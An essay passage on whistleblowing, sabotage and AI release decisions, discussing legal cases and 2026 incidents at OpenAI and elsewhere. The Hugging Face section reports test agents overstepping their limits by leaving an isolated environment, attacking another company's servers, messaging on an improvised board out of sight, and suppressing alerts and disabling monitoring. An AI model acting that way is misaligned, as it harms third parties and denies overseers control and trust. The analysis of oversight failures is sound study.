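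She could also go to prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer crime, makes it an offence to use a program or command to damage a computer intentionally and without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so corrupting a model's files would qualify. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year. If a training run uses 1,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, repeating two and a half hours of training would reach that threshold.

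Permission to use the files is no defence. Michael Thomas managed computer systems for a Texas software company and damaged them before he quit in 2011. He argued that his job included deleting files. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because his employer had never authorised him to do damage.

The same Act is more lenient with people who misuse information they are allowed to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that they do not exceed their authorised access just by having an improper purpose. State laws can be stricter, and a leaker may still be liable for breach of contract or for revealing trade secrets.

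The law on data poisoning by outsiders is less settled. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI*, which reproduces an article from The Conversation, says criminal penalties may apply under American or British computer-misuse laws. Deliberately interfering with a model would probably also breach the AI company's terms of service.

### The argument for sabotage as a last resort

The best argument for sabotage needs a more extreme case than the tester's. Suppose an engineer learns that her company will publish a model's weights tomorrow morning. She has seen good evidence that the model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus, and executives have read that evidence and decided to publish anyway. She can damage the release copy tonight. She might reason as follows:

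1. Publishing the weights will probably cause grave harm, and nobody will be able to reverse it.
2. Nobody with the authority to stop the release will do so in time.
3. Damaging the copy would do far less harm than publishing it.
4. The damage would probably prevent the harm.
5. It is permissible to damage property when these four things are true, just as one may break a window to rescue a child from a fire.

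The window example makes the last step plausible, so the dispute is mainly about whether the first four claims are ever true together.

An employee who sabotages a model may be wrong about the danger, however certain she is. Blake Lemoine was certain that Google's LaMDA was sentient, and most experts disagreed. A fire is obvious, but it takes specialists to judge whether a model really helps an amateur cause serious harm, and they may disagree. If she reports her concern to a regulator, it can investigate and drop the matter if she is wrong, whereas nobody checks her judgement before she damages the model's files.

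Her claim that nobody will act is also hard to establish in one night. Someone with time to damage a release usually has time to call a director, the head of security or an official. Poison Fountain's source made a much broader claim, that there was "no way to stop the advance of this technology". Eight months later OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause may be temporary, but it shows that companies can sometimes stop without anyone damaging their systems.

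It is hardest to judge whether sabotage is proportionate when the damage is hidden. The engineer may intend to ruin one file, but other teams may copy it before anyone notices. If a faulty model passes its tests, it could give customers wrong answers about medicines or write insecure software. If she alters the tests instead, she may hide a second danger she doesn't know about. Colleagues might also waste weeks looking for the cause of misbehaviour she planted, or wrongly conclude that their training method had failed.

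She might not prevent anything, either. Developers keep backups and checkpoints, so the company could restore the model within days. It would then look for the culprit and might cut safety staff off from the files they need to inspect.

Suppose, as before, that the logging failure has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm. Suppose also that the tester's sabotage delays the launch by three weeks but, because nobody learns about the logs, the delay has only a 5% chance of preventing the harm. The expected benefit is then $0.5 million. If there is also a 10% chance that the corrupted model reaches customers and does $20 million in damage, the expected cost is $2 million, so sabotage would do more harm than good even before she counts her own losses.

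The tester would also ruin her own evidence. Once the company learned that she had corrupted the files, it could blame the logging failure on her, and outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise. Honest colleagues who had reported the same fault would come under suspicion, and managers could use the case to treat other critics as security risks.

American courts ask similar questions when a defendant claims necessity. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for California and other western states said the defence requires a choice between evils, an imminent harm, a direct causal link between the act and preventing that harm, and no legal alternative. It rejected the defence for protesters who had disrupted a tax office over US policy in El Salvador, partly because they could have petitioned Congress. The tester would probably fail the last requirement, because there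 were still people she could warn.

None of this shows that sabotage could never be justified. The engineer's case would be strongest if she blocked the release without altering the model, for example by disconnecting the computer about to publish it, and immediately told the head of security. Nobody would receive a corrupted model, no test would be misleading, and the company could reverse her decision within the hour. She would still have acted without authority, but she would have given the company time to decide instead of secretly making the decision herself.

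### Civil disobedience

Telling people straight away would also bring her closer to civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls defined in 1971 as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that usually aims to change a law or policy. Rawls thought that accepting the legal consequences showed respect for the law in general. Because the breach is public, other people can judge the reasons for it.

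The article that SoylentNews reproduces treats data poisoning as a modern version of older protests. Its examples include Rosa Parks, whose refusal to sit at the back of an Alabama bus led to a 13-month boycott, and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. Corrupting a model is much more like salting the sugar. Parks acted openly and the police arrested her for it, while the hotel workers acted secretly and their salt reached a guest who had no part in the dispute.

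The Nimbus sit-ins at Google come closer to civil disobedience. The protesters occupied offices openly, stated their demand and risked arrest. People can also damage equipment openly. In 1980, eight Christian peace activists known as the Plowshares Eight hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles at a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and waited for the police. Even if they were wrong, they acted openly, so nobody later relied on a damaged nose cone without knowing about it.

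Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert and evasive resistance is sometimes permissible. Helping enslaved people escape is a persuasive example, since the helpers would have failed if they had announced their plans. Secretly sabotaging a model is different because it can expose users to a fault they don't know about, whereas the helpers' secrecy protected the people they were helping.

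### Martin Tripp, called both saboteur and whistleblower

Tesla hired Martin Tripp as a technician at its Nevada battery factory in October 2017. He came to believe his assembly line produced far too much scrap. He argued with colleagues, complained to managers and emailed Elon Musk twice about it. Musk replied at least once that reducing scrap had to be a "hardcore goal". Managers disciplined Tripp at least three times over conflicts with colleagues.

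In May 2018 Tripp wrote to several reporters and asked to remain anonymous. He claimed that Tesla produced much more scrap than it had disclosed, that it was further from its goal of making 5,000 Model 3s a week than Musk had said publicly, and that faster production had caused safety problems such as smoking batteries. Business Insider used his information in two articles. Tesla's investigators traced him through computer logs, and he admitted he was the source.

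Musk then told all staff by email that an employee had carried out "extensive and damaging sabotage". Tesla dismissed Tripp on 19 June and sued him the next day, accusing him in its *Complaint* of writing software that hacked its manufacturing system and of sending gigabytes of data to outsiders. Tripp denied the allegations, called himself a whistleblower and countersued for defamation, as Fortune (2018) reported.

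In *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Nevada ruled mostly for Tesla on these claims. Judge Miranda Du rejected Tripp's defamation claim, holding that Musk's remark about sabotage was substantially true or at most exaggerated. She reasoned that Tripp had done something Musk thought could harm Tesla's reputation, and that Tripp's lawyers had accepted a definition of sabotage as an act that tends to hamper. By that definition, almost any damaging leak would be sabotage. She did not find that Tripp had broken a machine or slowed production. Tesla's claims concerned trade secrets, his contract, his duty of loyalty and his use of computer data.

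Du also let Tesla's claim under Nevada's computer-crime law proceed. Tripp had permission to access the data, but the law forbids unauthorised use as well as unauthorised access. Tesla could still seek $261,919 for the cost of investigating him. But Du threw out its demand for $167 million over a fall in its share price, because the price had recovered within a day and Tesla's expert could not say that the articles had caused the fall.

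Tripp agreed in late 2020 to pay Tesla $400,000, on top of an earlier $25,000 sanction. Burnson (2020) wrote in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up* that Tripp admitted breaking the law. But according to Chiem (2020), in *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud*, the filing says only that he "does not contest" the claims. Tripp also acknowledged that an investment firm betting on a fall in Tesla's share price had paid for his countersuit. That is a reason to treat his account with caution, but it doesn't show that the firm was behind the original leak.

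Tripp was a whistleblower by Near and Miceli's definition, at least when he alleged that Tesla had misled investors and made unsafe batteries, whether or not he was right. He was not a saboteur, if that means someone who deliberately impairs a system. He first raised his concerns with his managers and the chief executive, but then went to the press, and most American whistleblower laws do not protect disclosures to the press. He took his allegations to the Securities and Exchange Commission only in July 2018, after Tesla had dismissed him. The settlement bars both sides from disparaging each other and bars Tripp from discussing his employment at Tesla.

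## How internal disputes affect release decisions and public safety

Whichever route the tester takes, someone else will decide what happens to the model. Her objection could lead to one or more of these outcomes.

| Outcome | What it could mean for the tester's company | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The launch moves back three weeks so that her team can finish testing | The executive in charge of the launch |
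| Added safeguards | A second system records the model's actions, so switching off the first set of logs no longer hides them | The product or security team, if the launch date stays the same |
| Narrower access | Two hundred business customers get the model, but the public doesn't | Executives, sometimes on a safety committee's advice |
| Cancellation | The company never releases the model | The chief executive or the board |
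| Release over objection | The model launches on the planned date, unchanged | The executive in charge of the launch |
| Loss of the objector | The tester resigns, or the company dismisses her | The tester or her managers |

Safeguards are usually the easiest change to win, because adding them doesn't have to delay a release. Microsoft, for example, blocked some of the prompts that Shane Jones had complained about but kept Copilot Designer available. A model may be released over a tester's objection without anyone deciding to do so, because it will launch on schedule if nobody responds to the tester. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had completed safety testing of its GPT-4o model in about a week to meet a launch date, and that members of its safety team had felt pressured to rush. OpenAI said it had not cut corners.

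When an objector leaves, later launches can become riskier too, because fewer people remain to spot faults. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team within days. Suppose each of five testers has an independent 30% chance of spotting a given fault. At least one of them will spot it about 83% of the time. If two leave after a dispute, that figure falls to about 66%, even if both were wrong about the fault they argued over.

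When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But a model can do harm during testing, before anyone proposes to release it, and the decision to stop a test may fall to whoever is on duty.

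### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times reported the exchange on 29 September, and The Straits Times republished the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

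The Times reporters had seen the messages, so this is better evidence than an unnamed source's memory. The reporters did not name the executives who replied. Employees told them that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved, according to the full text in DT Next. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it needed to "move faster" on security. In the statements the Times quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

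In July, agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models left an environment meant to be isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

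OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then. In late May an internal team noticed agents going online without permission and exchanging messages on a board they had improvised. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the board. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

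The June alert complicates the claim that the executives could have prevented the attack by listening to the two employees. The employees had warned about weak monitoring, but in June the monitoring did raise an alert, and the people who received it let the test continue. More monitoring might only have produced more alerts that staff judged harmless. OpenAI also needed a rule about when to stop a test, and nobody has reported whether the two employees asked for one.

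On the other hand, OpenAI's remedies suggest that the employees had found a real weakness. Its systems now page researchers and security engineers automatically when a model does something dangerous, and it is moving tests to more secure environments. If it had made these changes in the spring, the agents would probably have had much less time. The executives' insistence on speed may also have made staff reluctant to halt a test. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report on the attack contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

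The evidence of how OpenAI received warnings from outsiders is clearer. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote on Slack that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron could demonstrate the flaw, so OpenAI couldn't reasonably call its warning vague. Employees with less certain concerns can expect a worse response if a company first reacts to a proven flaw with irritation. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported.

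### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed the models' protections while assuring the public that it kept strict control over its tests. He says the company pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, because its culture put growth and speed above safety.

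OpenAI's staff saw the activity in May and June, but they may not have understood it or told an executive. The two employees' emails could help the state connect the weakness to executives, who received the emails and replied. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A court would find that easier to judge than a company's culture, because it can compare the written promise with what OpenAI built.

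OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that not all of these cases were cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This fault is much like the tester's logging failure.

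The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits it made from them, and pay $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. Eighty violations would bring only $400,000 in penalties. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled, but the order to change its practices is likely to matter more than the fine.

Pusateri objected that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out over an industry-wide problem, and said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI has also called the attack a "warning shot". Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their own models escaped tests and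 attacked other systems, which supports Pusateri's point that the problem is common but does not address the allegation that OpenAI had warnings and carried on.

No court has ruled on California's allegations. On 22 November Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. A public interest law nonprofit has sued separately, claiming that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Florida's lawsuit alleges more broadly that the company suppressed internal safety warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

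### Robbie Miller's email at Uber

Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car division, emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018 to warn that the test cars were routinely getting into accidents. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day that February, and that several of the backup drivers who were meant to take over in an emergency seemed poorly vetted or trained. The division's executives could have taken the cars off the road.

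Five days later one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been watching a video on her phone. Uber immediately suspended its tests on public roads. That December, The Information published Miller's email, and Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh with two employees in each car instead of one.

Miller had described the kind of failure that followed. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the operator's inattention was the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. Five days is a short time to retrain staff or hire a second operator for every car, but Uber's response to the crash shows that it could halt its tests in much less time.

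### The Tumbler Ridge debate

OpenAI's staff can also disagree about how to handle a user. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do, and some saw the messages as a sign of real violence to come. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. It said the activity had not met its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

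On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself (DW). Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. More than 30 lawsuits concern the attack (Mint, *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*), and British Columbia has also sued (Gulf News, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Some plaintiffs claim that executives put the company's image ahead of safety (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and notifies the police when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others.

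News reports differ on who made the decision. The Decoder attributes it to management, while Fortune (2026) describes the dozen employees as deciding among themselves. If managers overruled employees who wanted to call the police, OpenAI rejected its own employees' correct judgement. If the employees themselves decided against calling, the company's threshold for contacting police may have been the main problem.

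A report to the police might not have prevented the attack. Canadian police said afterwards that they had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report about the posts might have persuaded them to act again, or they might only have added it to their existing file.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

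In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults starting that December. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. According to a Wall Street Journal report in February 2026, she doubted that OpenAI could keep the content away from teenagers and thought its controls on child-exploitation material were too weak.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a period of leave, and told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Neither side has published evidence about the alleged discrimination. The timing fits both accounts. She was opposing a feature OpenAI still planned to launch, but a colleague's complaint could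 have come at any time.

OpenAI didn't launch adult mode in December, and postponed it again in March. The Journal reported that month that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would have given those minors access to the feature. Before the end of March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns.

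The error rate supports Beiermeister's worry about teenagers, whatever the truth about her dismissal. Her contribution to stopping the feature is harder to judge, because other staff and some of OpenAI's outside advisers had also objected, and investors had a commercial reason to worry about scandal. The case shows that an objection can persist after the objector is dismissed if other people share it.

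### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI executives cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the company's own researchers raised security concerns. The announcement came on 28 September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The two employees who sent the emails had received the opposite answer months earlier. By September, the executives had seen what a poorly contained model could do to another company. New safeguards had just failed to keep one of their own models off the internet, and the executives had paused training of their most capable models three days before the announcement. Investigators in several states were also watching. The research finding was probably more specific than the emails, but the executives also had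 much more to lose by ignoring it.

OpenAI's caution had limits. It resumed training on 1 October, according to California's complaint, and dismissed three safety researchers around the same date. One cancelled release is also weak evidence of how OpenAI treats objections when no recent attack is in the news.

### Would listening have prevented the harm?

Blaming an accident on an ignored warning requires showing that the warning identified the danger that followed and that acting on it would probably have helped. The cases differ a good deal on both points.

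| Case | What insiders warned about | How closely events matched | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI emails | Poor monitoring of models in testing | Partly; staff received an alert but let the test run | Months |
| Uber | Frequent collisions and badly trained operators | Closely | Five days |
| Tumbler Ridge | One user's descriptions of gun violence | Closely, though no date or target is known to have been in the posts | Eight months |
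| Adult mode | Teenagers reaching sexual content | Unknown, because OpenAI shelved the feature | Several months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A model exceeding its authority | Unknown, because OpenAI didn't release it | Weeks |

The Uber case most strongly supports the view that listening could have saved a life. The OpenAI emails look stronger now than they would have in the spring. An executive reading then that monitoring was poor might have imagined a spy stealing a model, a model cheating on its tests, or just incomplete records. After July, the same sentence reads like a prediction that agents would attack another company. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect of hindsight in 1975 by asking people how likely various outcomes of historical events had been. Those he told what had happened rated that outcome as more likely, and most didn't realise that knowing it had influenced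 them.

To avoid hindsight bias, a fair judge should ask what the emails gave the executives reason to do at the time, without counting the attack as proof. This does not excuse the executives, because even a general warning can justify a small precaution, such as asking a security engineer to review the monitoring before the next test.

Press coverage creates a different bias. Journalists rarely write about a danger that never appeared or a problem that a company quietly fixed. Suppose an AI company runs 200 tests and launches, with these invented results:

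| What happened beforehand | Number | Later incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff objected and managers overruled them | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Staff objected and managers made changes | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Nobody objected | 160 | 8 | 5% |

An incident followed a quarter of the overruled objections. If newspapers report only those five incidents, readers may conclude that overruling staff always leads to disaster, and they won't hear about the eight incidents that nobody predicted. The full figures still reflect badly on the managers, because incidents were five times as common when they overruled staff as when they made changes.

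Even the full table would not establish how much acting on objections helps. Managers may tend to act on the most alarming objections and overrule the weakest. In that case, the projects they changed were more dangerous to begin with, and the changes prevented more harm than the table suggests. If managers instead make changes only when a fix is easy, the difference between changed and unchanged projects partly reflects how easy the problems were to solve.

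### The records a fair count would need

No AI company is known to publish figures like these. To produce them, a company would have to record:

- every safety objection on the day someone makes it, including what the person thinks could happen and how soon;
- who decided what to do, what they knew and why they chose it;
- what happened within a fixed period, such as a year, even if nothing did; and
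- every incident, including those nobody had warned about.

Reviewers who don't know the outcomes could then judge how specific each warning was. This would reduce hindsight bias, because they would read an email about monitoring without knowing that an attack followed.

The public record of incidents is incomplete. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, according to the account of California's complaint in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework and promised in it to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". This could help outsiders count incidents, but they would still not learn how many followed a warning from staff.

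Companies also have a legal reason to avoid keeping a log of objections. If OpenAI had recorded every overruled warning, California's lawyers would ask for the log first. Lawyers might advise staff to raise concerns by phone, which would leave the company with less information when it most needs it. To address this, a regulator could collect the records in confidence and publish only industry-wide totals. Alternatively, courts could treat a missing record as evidence against a company, which would make keeping a log the safer choice.

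### What delay and false alarms cost

If managers stopped every launch that someone objected to, they would also stop many safe ones. The tester's calculation about disclosure also applies to delaying a launch. Suppose three more weeks of tests would cost her company $3 million in lost sales and have a 50% chance of preventing the $100 million harm. The delay is worth it if the chance of real danger is 10%, but not if it is 5%.

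The managers could also start with a one-day delay, which would cost about $143,000 at the same rate. Another team could use that day to check whether a harmless bug explains the missing logs, and the managers could then decide about the other 20 days with a much better estimate of the danger.

A delay can also hurt people who would have benefited from the model. OpenAI goes further, arguing that releasing AI widely makes society safer. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws rather than by stopping people from driving. The comparison is reasonable for a product whose faults users can notice and survive. But it does little to justify rushing an internal test, because the public can't use a model that is still being tested, while its escape can still harm Hugging Face and other organisations.

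False alarms also make people inside a company more likely to ignore warnings. If a monitoring tool sends staff 200 alerts a week and only one is serious, they will get used to dismissing them, and a manager may stop reading emails from a colleague who has been wrong five times. However, stopping a test is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if staff are often wrong. If a pause costs $50,000 and would have an even chance of preventing $100 million in harm if the danger were real, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 0.1%. The staff on call in June could therefore have reasonably stopped the evaluation even if they thought it was almost certainly safe.

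Mistakenly reporting a user to the police can seriously harm an innocent person. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the difficulty of balancing public safety against people's privacy from companies and governments. Suppose OpenAI's system flags 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and five of those users will go on to attack someone. If staff report four of the five but also 5% of the other users, the police will receive about 504 reports, and fewer than 1% will concern a future attacker. Officers could then visit the homes of around 500 people who had only written a violent story or vented their anger.

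Those police reports might still be worth making if they prevented even one school shooting, but OpenAI could reduce the harm by having trained specialists review each case and by giving the police only the relevant messages. It could also set different thresholds for different responses. An employee could pause a test on suspicion alone, while a report to the police would need a second person to agree that the danger was credible, even if not clearly imminent.
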